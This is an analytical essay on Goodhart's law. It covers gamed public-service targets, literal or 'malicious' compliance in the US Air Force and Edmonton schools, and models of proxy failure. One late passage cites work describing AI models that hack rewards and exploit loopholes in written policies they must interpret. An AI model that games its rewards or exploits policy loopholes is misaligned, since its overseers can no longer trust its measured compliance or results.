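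Federal rules require a captain to ensure that every mechanical irregularity noticed in flight is entered in the aircraft's log. Mechanics must then repair the fault or formally record that the repair can wait. If a pilot reports a loose armrest when the aircraft stops for the night, the paperwork delays nobody. If the report comes ten minutes before departure and takes 25 minutes to clear, the flight leaves 15 minutes late, which is just enough to be counted as delayed in the official statistics unless it makes up time. The pilot has followed the rule in both cases, and the second report may be honest.

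The US Department of Transportation counted fewer than six in ten of American's flights as on time that September, compared with more than eight in ten for the large US airlines together. The airline threatened to take the union to court, the two sides went back to negotiating, and the pilots approved a new contract in December. The gap of more than 20 percentage points is not really comparable with the far smaller effect Mas found among police officers, because delays spread from one flight to another. A police officer who makes one fewer arrest does not stop a colleague from making another, but a late aircraft is also late for its next flight, and its crew may be late for a different one.

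The punctuality figures also do not separate flights delayed by log entries from flights delayed by a pilot's illness or an earlier flight's late arrival, and they do not measure how many of the reported faults needed attention. Some of American's aircraft did have serious defects that autumn, when rows of seats came loose in flight on several of its Boeing 757s. To measure literal compliance on its own, a researcher would need the logs, with the time of each entry and what the mechanics found. A rise in trivial faults reported at the gate would be fairly good evidence that pilots were using the rule to cause delay, but if overnight reports rose too, pilots might only have stopped overlooking things.

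## How performance targets came to be gamed, 1975 to the 2000s

Managers who cannot get willing work out of a rule book or a contract can instead judge people by their results and let them decide how to achieve them. A government agency that answered for its results would not need detailed rules, and from the 1980s this idea appealed to many reformers. *From Red Tape to Results* (1993), the report of a review under the American vice-president Al Gore, argued that federal employees were good people trapped in bad systems. To publicise it, Gore smashed a government ashtray with a hammer on television, because the purchasing rules specified how many pieces it could break into.

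In 1999, Tony Blair's government in Britain promised public bodies "earned autonomy", meaning less inspection for those with good results. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that many public managers liked targets too. They had been pursuing conflicting goals that nobody had fully stated, so they failed whatever they did. With targets, they knew what counted as success. The Soviet Union had run its factories by targets for some 60 years, and its system was collapsing just as Western governments adopted the idea.

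### Goodhart's footnote and Campbell's warning

Goodhart's law began as a joke about the money supply. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The equations fitted past data well, which helped the Bank argue for abolishing the ceilings on bank lending. If the relationship was stable, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The ceilings ended in 1971, along with the cartel through which the big banks had fixed their rates.

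Within about two years, the equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant, so nobody knew what would happen when it changed. Once the banks were free to compete, they bid for deposits while keeping loans cheap, and sometimes paid more interest on deposits than they charged on loans. A company could then borrow at 10 per cent, say, deposit the money at 11 and keep the difference. Bankers called this the merry-go-round, and it raised M3 even though nobody was spending more. In one half of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent. Officials attributed perhaps a third of the error in their forecast to the merry-go-round.

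M1, a narrower measure, stayed largely in line with the predictions, according to the Bank of England's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in other countries, and that the failure was nearly always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he drew on this for what he later called a "jocular footnote" (Goodhart, 1997, *Whither Now?*): a regularity found in past statistics will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes".

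The British episode is weaker evidence for the law than its fame suggests. Nobody was judging the banks by M3, so they had no reason to game it. The government had changed the conditions that the old relationship depended on, and Goodhart had warned colleagues in February 1971 that this would make M3 misleading. M3 would probably have grown faster than the equation predicted even if the Bank had ignored it.

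In a 1974 conference paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell had already given a warning that fits performance targets better. Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. When President Nixon promised to reduce crime, for example, police forces recorded serious offences as minor ones. In Texarkana, a private firm paid according to pupils' test results taught them the answers to questions from the test. This made the test results unreliable, as in Goodhart's remark, and also wasted the children's lessons.

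The version most people now quote comes from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the auditing of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, note that she was following an earlier writer, Hoskin. According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, Strathern was discussing examination results. If nearly every student is expected to get an upper second-class degree and does, employers can no longer use the degree to choose between them, even if they all earned it honestly. Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's "tend to" and doesn't allow for a measure that gets worse but remains useful.

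### Why effort moves to what is measured

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that rewarding measurable work can do more harm than good when employees also have tasks that the employer can't measure. A teacher, for instance, might be expected to teach basic skills, which a test can measure, and to encourage curiosity, which it can't. Both take time, so a teacher who is paid a bonus for test scores gives up some of it by spending time on curiosity. If curiosity matters enough, the school may do better to pay a flat salary. It could also divide the jobs, so that some people do the measurable work for a bonus and others do the rest for a salary.

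The economist George Baker (a different Baker from the one who studied Ontario's schools) asked in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) how large the bonus should be. In a simple version of his model, a worker can put effort into two activities. Each unit of effort on the first adds v₁ to what the employer really wants and p₁ to the measure. For the second activity, the amounts are v₂ and p₂. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it the worker does, so e units spent on an activity cost the worker e²/2. If the employer pays a bonus of b for each point on the measure, the worker chooses e = bp₁ for the first activity and e = bp₂ for the second. The total value produced, minus the cost of the effort, is then highest when

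b = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂) / (p₁² + p₂²)

The numerator is large when the actions that raise the measure also raise value. Suppose an ambulance service rewards quick responses, and sending crews out faster adds 1 to both the measure and value. A second activity also adds 1 to the measure. It could be planning better routes, which is just as valuable; altering the log, which is worth nothing; or moving ambulances away from patients who need them more, which does harm.

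| Second activity | Its effect on value | Best bonus | Net gain at the best bonus | Net gain if the bonus is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning better routes | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altering the log | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moving ambulances from where they are needed | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With a bonus of 1, the service's measured score improves by the same amount in all three rows, so a manager who looked only at the score could not tell a success from a loss. Knowing that quick responses had gone with good care in the past would not help either, because the outcome depends on how staff raise the score once they have a reason to.

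In this version of Baker's model, people who get no bonus make no effort, which is too pessimistic. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without one, which is why a flat salary can be the best choice in their model. Bevan and Hood describe "saints", who report their own failures, and "honest triers", who at least do not hide them. St George's hospital in London twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplants, and stopped the operations itself. But Bevan and Hood expect some honest people to start gaming when they see how honesty hurts them.

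### Eight minutes for an ambulance

From 1996 English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. From 2001 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) services. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, call this "naming and shaming". Managers of trusts with poor ratings also risked losing their jobs. The eight-minute target became central to the ambulance ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

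Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement examined the recorded response times. If a service records times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly past eight minutes, because traffic and distance don't depend on the target. In some services, the number rose to a sharp spike at eight minutes and dropped abruptly afterwards. Late crews driving faster are unlikely to explain why so many arrived just within the target and so few just missed it. More likely, somebody had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

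A service that reached 700 of 1,000 calls in time could report 75 per cent instead of 70 by altering only 50 records.

Services also had ways to improve the figure without altering any times. They differed on when to start the clock. They classed anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening, and differences between patients can hardly explain so wide a range. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes. Because priority depended on the official category, some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases in the top category.

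### Exempting pupils in Texas

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools largely by the percentage of pupils who passed a state test. Schools could exempt some children, such as those with severe learning difficulties and recent immigrants who spoke little English. The exemptions made sense, because a test in a language that a child can't read measures very little. But they also allowed a school to raise its pass rate by choosing who took the test.

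Suppose 70 of a school's 100 pupils would pass a test, and the school wants a pass rate of 80 per cent. It can teach ten more pupils well enough to pass, which may take years. Or it can exempt 13 of those who would fail, which raises the pass rate to 70 out of 87 without teaching anyone more. The exempted children may then get less attention because their results no longer count.

John Bohte and Kenneth Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, used test exemptions in Texas school districts to study what they called organisational cheating. They linked it to difficult tasks and scarce resources more than to dishonest staff. A district with many poor pupils and large classes has more difficulty reaching the same pass rate and fewer resources to do it, so exempting pupils is more tempting. But such districts may also have more children who need exemptions, so an exemption rate alone cannot show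 that a school cheated.

Changes over time are stronger evidence. In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Walter Haney (2000) found that the number of tenth-grade pupils in special education, whose results did not count, nearly doubled between 1994 and 1998. Real disabilities are unlikely to have become that much more common in four years, and Haney concluded that exclusions accounted for a substantial part of the apparent rise in pass rates. Later, when a federal law required every state to test its pupils, critics accused state governments of similar tactics. *Accountability Games* examines how generously states exempted pupils with disabilities.

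### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

These cases fit a pattern that economists first described in Soviet factories. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) identified the same three kinds of gaming in British public services after 1998.

A ratchet effect arises when planners base next year's target on this year's results. A factory manager who could produce 125 per cent of the plan will produce 105, because 125 would become the new minimum. In a threshold effect, performance moves towards the target from above and below. Services below the target try harder, but those above it gain nothing from staying there and may slip back. English ambulance services, for example, aimed for 75 per cent and rarely went far beyond it. A government that tries to prevent one effect tends to worsen the other, because giving everyone the same target lets the best performers relax, while basing each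 one's target on past results gives them a reason to hold back.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something that matters but nobody measures. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, probably an underestimate. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some left them outside in ambulances until staff were sure of meeting the limit, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

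Bevan and Hood also discuss the altered ambulance times under output distortion, but false reporting is better treated separately. An auditor could have caught the ambulance services because their figures were false, whereas the eye hospital's figures were true and would have passed a check of every appointment. Hood and Piotrowska make a similar distinction when they compare gaming to avoiding tax rather than evading it. Their classic example of gaming is a Soviet cartoon about a factory that has a target for tons of nails and makes a single gigantic one. The nail is useless, but the factory reports its weight accurately.

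Gaming and lying often occur together. In *Take aim at NHS targets*, the health economist John Appleby recalls both "gaming and straight lying" under an efficiency index of the early 1990s. Some health authorities gamed the index by choosing whichever operations did most for their score. Other cases are hard to classify, as when a target required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Every target needs definitions of terms like "bed", so the reformers who wanted to get rid of rule books ended up writing new ones. Hood and Piotrowska found the same problem in public spending, where each new category the Treasury created to control spending gave departments another way to reclassify it.

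### How much really improved

Despite the gaming, patients in England did wait less. In 2002, 23 per cent of those in emergency departments stayed more than four hours. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of those surveyed said they had, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. If the surveys are comparable, the improvement was real but perhaps half as large as in the official figures.

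Differences within the United Kingdom provide better evidence, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. According to LSE, the London university where Bevan works, the four health services had broadly similar funding and goals, so the ratings probably explain much of the gap.

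False reporting is unlikely to explain the shorter waiting lists. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 English trusts and found errors in the waiting figures at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three. An earlier investigation had found nine trusts that improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. But the checks were occasional, and ministers who wanted good news had little reason to order more. Better audits still would not have revealed what hospitals neglected in order to shorten the lists. Researchers found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of adult intensive care.

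Bevan knew the evidence of gaming well, but still concluded in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care. This seems right for waiting times. Patients want to avoid long waits, so a hospital that actually shortens them has done some good. But an ambulance that arrives in eight minutes is useful only if it carries what the patient needs. Officials took this into account when they later redesigned the ambulance targets. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, they shortened the limit for the most urgent calls to seven minutes, but counted the time until the right vehicle arrived.

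## Officials who obey orders to the letter, 2015 to 2026

Governments run much of their business by direct orders rather than targets. An official who dislikes an order can sometimes undermine it more by obeying it to the letter than by refusing. Refusing risks dismissal, but exact obedience is hard to punish, and whoever gave the order has to explain the result.

### Uncivil obedience

Bulman-Pozen and Pozen coined "uncivil obedience" as the counterpart of civil disobedience, in which protesters openly break a law and usually accept the punishment. They set five conditions for it. The act must be conscientious, meaning deliberate and based on a sincere belief about right and wrong. It must communicate criticism of a law or policy. The protester must want to change or disrupt that law or policy for everyone, not just escape it personally. The act must be legal, or the protester must reasonably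 believe that it clearly is. Finally, it must involve what they call legal provocation, meaning that it jars people by following the rules more closely than anyone normally does.

The Californian drivers who kept to 55 miles an hour in April 1993 met all five conditions. They belonged to the National Motorists Association, which wanted Congress to repeal the national speed limit, which dated from the 1970s oil embargo. One of them said the protest showed how ridiculous driving at 55 was and how frustrated it made everyone else. Other drivers wouldn't have recognized a single car at that speed as a protest, so the group needed many cars, or at least stickers in the rear windows. Congress repealed the limit in 1995, but oil had become cheaper by then, so the drivers don't deserve much of the credit.

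This was direct uncivil obedience, because the drivers obeyed the same law they opposed. Officials can do this too. When Theodore Roosevelt ran New York's police commission in the 1890s, he strictly enforced a law that closed saloons on Sundays. He said the police had used the law mainly to blackmail saloon keepers, and he argued that full enforcement might get it repealed. In the indirect form, people use one rule to attack another policy. For example, several American states made doctors follow a 2000 federal protocol for abortion pills, although the federal drug regulator did not require it and most doctors had moved to lower doses. The legislators could say they were only following federal safety advice.

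Malicious compliance is broader than uncivil obedience. A clerk who carries out a foolish order to spite a supervisor, tells nobody and wants no reform is complying maliciously but not protesting. A union that works to rule purely for higher pay also falls outside the definition of uncivil obedience, though Bulman-Pozen and Pozen expect most unions to have mixed motives.

### Two objections

Markovits (2016), in *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law*, accepted that such protests happen but denied that they form a new category. He divided the examples by the kind of authority involved. A state governs people who never individually agreed to its laws, and he argued that to do so legitimately it must make its requirements clear and demand nothing more. Drivers who keep to the 55 mph limit and obey every other traffic law have therefore done all the state can require, and they are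 not being uncivil.

Employers and employees, by contrast, have agreed to work together for a limited purpose. No agreement can foresee everything, so each side owes the other some good faith. Employees who work to rule just to extract concessions break that duty, much as Lord Justice Buckley held in the British railway case of 1972. Their conduct is disobedient as well as uncivil, so Markovits concluded that "uncivil obedience" is an oxymoron. He made exceptions for employees resisting an exploitative employer and for mixed systems such as American federalism, where states are partly subjects of the federal government and partly its partners.

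Correa (2016), in *Civil Dissent by Obedience and Disobedience*, objected that uncivil obedience is a form of civil disobedience, because the protesters provoke people by disobeying a custom, in this case driving faster than 55. He compared them to Socrates, who may have defied Athenian custom by drinking the hemlock when his friends expected him to escape. Correa is right that obeying a rule provokes nobody unless people usually ignore it. But the police can fine a driver for breaking the speed limit and not for breaking a custom, and his broader category obscures that difference.

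Markovits's reply is fairly convincing about motorists, but officials don't fit neatly into either of his groups. An air force officer takes orders from above, as a citizen does, but has also volunteered for a job with a definite purpose. Shinar (2013), in *Dissenting from Within*, notes that officials swear oaths and have a duty to use their powers. Their superiors can reasonably expect more than literal obedience. Motorists don't have to justify driving at 55, but an official who carries out an order in a way meant to defeat its purpose has arguably not obeyed it.

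The official's motive therefore matters, but it is hard to establish. In 1982 critics accused the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Anne Gorsuch, of deliberately applying the Clean Air Act rigidly so that Congress would weaken it. She replied that she was fulfilling her oath of office. Two cases from 2025 raised the same question.

### The Tuskegee Airmen videos

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes "under whatever name they appear". Within days the US Air Force withdrew a course from its basic training because of three videos, as an internal memo explained. One was about the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black fighter pilots of the Second World War, and another was about the Women Air Force Service Pilots, civilians who ferried military aircraft. The third was called "Breaking Barriers". The memo soon appeared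 on social media, according to Task & Purpose's *Boot camp recruits will learn about Tuskegee Airmen, Air Force insists*.

The Air Force at first confirmed that it had removed the courses and said it would "fully execute and implement all directives" in the president's orders. The next day an official said the videos were not the direct focus of the removal. On Sunday 26 January Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, called the removal "malicious compliance". The new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, answered "Amen!" and later announced the decision had been "immediately reversed", as Army Times' *Air Force reinstates course with Tuskegee Airmen video after outcry* reports.

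Lieutenant General Brian Robinson, who ran the training command, gave a different account that day, saying that the Air Force had not removed the airmen's history from any training. He said it had revised a block of lessons that also contained DEI material, which delayed one group of trainees, and that teaching would resume on Monday. He did not say what the DEI material was. On Monday the Air Force's chief of staff, General David Allvin, also denied any removal (Allvin, 2025, *CSAF Statement on Faithfully Implementing Executive Orders*). He wrote that from the first day he had allowed "no slow-rolling, no foot-dragging", that "disguising and renaming are not compliance", and that he would hold people accountable for anything less than full compliance. The Air Force had changed its reading of the president's order, although the order itself was the same.

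### Edmonton's book list

The wording of the order matters much more in the Canadian case. In July 2025 Alberta's education minister, Demetrios Nicolaides, told school boards to remove all "explicit sexual content" from their libraries by 1 October. The Government of Alberta's *Standards for the Selection, Availability, and Access of School Library Materials* (2025) defined this as "content containing a detailed and clear depiction of a sexual act". A depiction could be "a written passage, illustration, photographic or digital image, video or audio file". Religious texts were exempt, as was material such as encyclopaedias if it was "for information" and "not narrative". The ban therefore still covered novels, and it had no exemption for literary merit. Vaguer sexual content was allowed only from Grade 10, at about age fifteen.

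Fluker (2025), in *New Standards (or is it a Book Ban?) in Alberta K-12 Schools*, warned on 15 July that the new standards were carelessly drafted. He searched online and found a court judgment about a sexual assault in 30 seconds, then asked whether a school library would break the rules by letting pupils read it.

Edmonton's public school board hired 11 teachers for four weeks that summer to check its books for explicit content, at a cost of $43,000, according to CBC News' *New details show vigorous, pricey process to identify explicit books in Edmonton* (2026). The resulting list, leaked in late August, had more than 200 titles for removal, including Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*. Dozens more, such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *The Great Gatsby*, would be off limits to pupils below Grade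 10.

Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, called the list "vicious compliance". According to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM, she said her government had never intended to target such books and would "hold their hand" if the board needed help to follow the policy's intent. In *Board Chair statement on books removed from school libraries* (2025), Julie Kusiek, who chaired the board, told concerned families and other residents that staff had listed only books that directly met the order's criteria. She also said that the trustees had opposed the changes beforehand and that the libraries would lose "several excellent books". She told anyone with a complaint to contact the minister.

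In early September Nicolaides told boards to stop removing books and drawing up lists. His revised order, issued on 8 September, banned only a "visual depiction", such as a drawing, photograph or video. He said images had been the government's main concern from the start, according to Farrell's *Alberta bans sexual images in school library books under revised order* (2025). If so, the first order was badly drafted, since its definition listed written passages first. The Centre for Free Expression's *Embarrassed Alberta Revises Its School Censorship Order* (2025) argued that Smith was blaming the board for following the minister's instructions faithfully.

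### Protest, fear or an honest reading

An official who obeys an order with absurd results may be protesting against the order, may fear punishment for doing too little, or may honestly think the order requires it. The result alone seldom shows which explanation is right, but four other kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | Protest | Fear | Honest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the official applies the wording | Strictest where it will embarrass the rule-maker | Removes anything doubtful | Applies the same test to everything |
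| Questions beforehand | Few, since an answer might spoil the effect | Many, if asking seems safe and there is time | Some, about the unclear parts |
| Publicity | Seeks it | Avoids it | Has no strong interest in it |
| Past practice | Much more literal than usual | Cautious whenever penalties threaten | Much the same as usual |

Evidence helps to identify motive only if it is more likely under one motive than under the others. In an invented example, 100 school boards receive the same broad order. Ten want to discredit it, 30 are afraid and 60 are just trying to follow it. If nine in ten of each group list *The Handmaid's Tale*, 90 boards list it and nine of those are protesting. The share of protesters is one in ten, the same as among all the boards. The novel's presence on a list is therefore weak evidence of motive when the order covers written passages. Suppose also that eight of the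 protesting boards send their lists to the press, along with three of the frightened boards and six of those just trying to follow the order. Protesters then make up eight of the 17 boards that sought publicity, but only two of the 83 that did not.

Statements about motives are weak evidence. Officials who admitted to sabotage would risk their jobs, and politicians whose order has gone wrong have a reason to blame whoever carried it out. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen also point out that a protester need not be candid. Legislators can say they care only about patients' safety when everyone understands that they are attacking abortion.

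#### The Air Force

The Air Force seems to have acted more out of fear or haste than in protest. The order did not mention history videos, so the Air Force was not following its exact wording. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Air Force scraps course that used videos of Tuskegee Airmen* reports that the lack of clear guidance had sent the Air Force and other agencies "scrambling to take the broadest approach". If many agencies did this at once, shared uncertainty explains it better than a saboteur in each.

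Allvin also threatened to punish people who removed too little, but said nothing about those who removed too much. Suppose an officer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a superior will treat leaving a video in place as defiance, and that this would be 50 times as bad for the officer as having to restore a lesson later. On average, leaving the video in place is then at least five times as bad for the officer as removing it, so even a loyal officer who admires the Tuskegee Airmen would remove it.

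The memo was internal, and once it spread, the generals tried to minimise what had happened. This also suggests, though less firmly, that nobody was trying to embarrass the president, since someone with that aim would have wanted publicity. But the person who chose the videos may not have shared the generals' aims, and anyone who wanted a scandal could have expected a memo like this to leak. Shinar notes that officials' resistance can blend into routine administration so well that nobody detects it. In their exchange, neither Britt nor Hegseth identified anyone who had meant to cause trouble.

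The Air Force may instead have acted in good faith. The Review-Journal's report suggests that the problem may have been the DEI coursework that contained the videos, not the videos themselves. If so, withdrawing the course, editing it and restoring it within days was a reasonable way to carry out the order. The Air Force could have supported this explanation by publishing what it cut. The public record does not show whether anyone asked for guidance first, or how the training command had handled similar orders.

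#### The Edmonton school board

The school board had a much clearer text to follow, so it more likely read the order honestly. Its staff appear to have used the order's own categories, since they kept *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for older pupils instead of removing it. The work also took eleven teachers four weeks, and a board that only wanted to embarrass the minister could have picked a dozen classics in an afternoon.

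Some choices are harder to defend. *Brave New World* has plenty of sex but describes little of it in detail, and the order exempted "indirect references to sexual acts". To test whether the reviewers were selective, someone could give the passages behind each decision, without titles or authors, to readers who had only the order's definitions. If those readers would allow many of the famous books the reviewers rejected but agreed with the reviewers about the obscure ones, protest would look more likely. If they found the reviewers too strict with both, caution would be the better explanation.

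The strongest evidence against the board is the province's promise, reported in the Investigative Journalism Foundation's *Edmonton banning Margaret Atwood book Alberta government promised wouldn't be touched*, that its restrictions would spare Atwood's novel. Reviewers who had heard this could have asked the ministry to confirm it in writing. Kusiek's statement mentions that the trustees objected to the changes, but not that they asked whether the province really meant to include novels. But the order explicitly covered written passages, and a promise made outside it did not amend it, so staff who left the book on the shelf would have been relying on the government's goodwill.

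The trustees' earlier opposition does not show malice either. An official who objects to an order, loses the argument and then carries it out is doing what most governments would want. The board also did not announce its list, although whoever leaked it may well have been protesting. The trustees, the teachers who read the books and the person who leaked the list could have had different motives. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen count a group's act as uncivil obedience only if most of its members, or at least its leaders, have the required intentions. Kusiek used the leak to criticise the order, but that does not show that the board drew up the list for that purpose.

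A comparison with other boards would have helped test Smith's accusation, but Nicolaides paused the first order too soon for one. Calgary's board was still reviewing more than half a million titles when the Edmonton list leaked, according to LiveWire Calgary's *EPSB list of banned books leaked as CBE continues reviewing titles* (2025). If boards that supported the policy had produced similar lists under that order, the accusation would have been very hard to sustain.

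Boards' responses to the revised order allow a partial comparison. For *Here Are the Books Banned from Alberta School Libraries*, McKay (2026) obtained the reports that boards had to send the minister and found that 41 of 63 had removed books. Calgary flagged 44 titles out of 700,000, many of them for only one or two images. A French-language board removed a novel because its cover showed a cartoon banana wearing a condom as a hat, saying it had acted "out of abundance of caution". It also removed an annual for teenage girls that contained no banned images, because the board thought it too mature for elementary pupils. Nicolaides said that some boards had removed books the order did not cover and that he had asked them to put those back.

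These boards went further than a narrower and clearer order required, and their stated reasons suggest caution more than protest. Edmonton's longer list came from an order that explicitly included novels, so the evidence suggests that staff read the order honestly, perhaps with some caution in doubtful cases. Supporting Smith's charge of viciousness would take more evidence, such as messages showing that staff chose books to cause embarrassment.

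## Whether literal compliance and target gaming are one Goodhart phenomenon

Edmonton's reviewers followed the wording of an order, and the English ambulance services that altered their response times improved a figure. In both cases, people satisfied a proxy without serving its purpose. Some researchers therefore treat literal compliance and target gaming as a single phenomenon, described by Goodhart's law. But the likeness could be superficial, or the two could share this gap between proxy and purpose but have different causes. The answer matters for choosing a remedy, because a single phenomenon should respond to the same treatment whether the proxy is a rule or a number.

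### The argument for one phenomenon

On this view, the number of rules staff keep and the number of calls they close are both proxies for good work, and both can fail as measures once people have a reason to raise them. In a University of Bonn (2023) interview about "proxy failure", a researcher gave test scores as another example.

Writers on AI have extended the argument to rules and instructions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) counts exploiting loopholes as an instance of Goodhart's law. A proxy leaves out some of what matters, and someone who optimizes it hard enough will sacrifice any amount of what it leaves out for a slightly higher score. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes regulations as structurally similar to the rewards that train AI models. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a paper on AI models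 that make financial decisions, adds that a written policy becomes a target when the model that must comply with it also decides what compliance means. The British train drivers of 1972 were in that position, since they had to follow the engine inspection rule and also decided how long it took to "satisfy themselves".

### A clerk with five ways of working

To compare the two, suppose a call centre gives its clerks ten rules, such as confirming the caller's address and reading out a privacy notice. The centre wants to solve callers' problems. It can't easily count the problems solved, but it can count the rules a clerk follows and the calls she closes. She has five ways to spend the day.

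| Way of working | Rules kept (of ten) | Calls closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary work | 9 | 60 | 50 |
| Slow literalism | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Dropping calls | 9 | 90 | 20 |
| Careful work | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Passing hard calls to colleagues | 10 | 50 | 30 |

In customary work, the clerk skips one time-consuming rule, as everybody does. In slow literalism, she follows that rule and reads the privacy notice at dictation speed. When she drops calls, she hangs up on anyone with a long story and logs the call as closed. When she passes hard calls to colleagues, they solve some of them but lose time, which the last column accounts for.

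Suppose the company disciplines clerks only for breaking rules. A clerk who wants to do as much damage as she safely can will choose slow literalism and solve 22 problems. A clerk who cares only about her score has no reason to prefer this method, because careful work and passing on hard calls also score ten. She might solve 22, 30 or 45 problems, depending on her mood or on which method tires her least.

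Now suppose the company scraps the ten rules, expects at least 50 calls a day and pays a bonus for each call. The score-maximiser and the hostile clerk both drop calls, solve 20 problems each and collect the bonus. Only a clerk who cares enough about the callers to give up some money carries on as before and solves 50.

The company could also require both ten rules and 50 calls. This leaves only careful work and passing on hard calls.

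| Clerk | Ten rules required | Call target | Ten rules and 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Slow literalism (22) | Dropping calls (20) | Passing on hard calls (30) |
| Score-maximiser | Any of three (22, 30 or 45) | Dropping calls (20) | Careful work (45) or passing on hard calls (30) |
| Well-meaning | Careful work (45) | Customary work (50) | Careful work (45) |

Compared with the call target alone, the double requirement raises the number of problems each hostile clerk solves from 20 to 30 but lowers the number each well-meaning clerk solves from 50 to 45. If the office has only these two kinds of clerk, the change increases the total number of problems solved when more than a third of them are hostile.

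The call target leads the hostile clerk and the greedy clerk to behave the same way, so a manager who saw 90 closed calls could not tell which one he employed. Under the rules, however, a clerk with a perfect score may have solved anywhere from 22 to 45 problems, depending on his motive. This is awkward for the one-phenomenon view, which attributes the damage to pushing up the score.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

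*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" to mean a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when somebody optimises the proxy. It describes four variants, all of which can occur when an employer uses rule-keeping as a measure of performance.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error. A manager who promotes the clerks with the cleanest records picks some diligent people, but also some who got easy callers in the week of the audit. If luck and diligence are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, clerks whose records are ten points above average are typically only five points above average in diligence. Nobody has gamed the record, and it is still useful. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

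Extremal Goodhart happens when pressure on a measure pushes it outside the range anyone had observed. A company whose clerks have always followed between six and nine rules may notice that those who follow nine solve the most problems. It may then assume that ten would be better still, but in the example the tenth rule reduces the number of problems solved by at least five. Much of the disruption on the railways was of this kind, because managers had little experience of running trains while everyone followed every rule. Sometimes the process itself changes at the extreme, as when traffic approaches a runway's capacity and aircraft begin to queue.

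Causal Goodhart happens when someone misunderstands why a measure and a goal are correlated. Suppose experienced clerks follow more rules and also solve more problems, because experience helps with both. A manager who orders novices to follow every rule will raise their compliance scores without giving them any experience. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The pupils do better on two different tests, but their scores on one become a worse predictor of their scores on the other.

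Adversarial Goodhart requires a second person with their own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it further. In adversarial misalignment, the person already wants something different and takes advantage of how the authority will use the measure. In a cobra effect, the authority's incentive changes what the person wants, and they model the new aim as the old aim plus the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

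Target gaming is usually a cobra effect. Ambulance managers had no private interest in whether a crew took eight minutes or nine until their jobs depended on it. A work-to-rule is closer to adversarial misalignment, since the union already wanted higher pay before it used the rules to press for it. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model also suits a work-to-rule, because the authority in the model permits any conduct that scores above a threshold, much as an employer permits any conduct that follows the rules. The fit is imperfect because their misaligned agent exploits an authority that keeps selecting by the measure, while an employer facing a work-to-rule would gladly set the rules aside for a few weeks.

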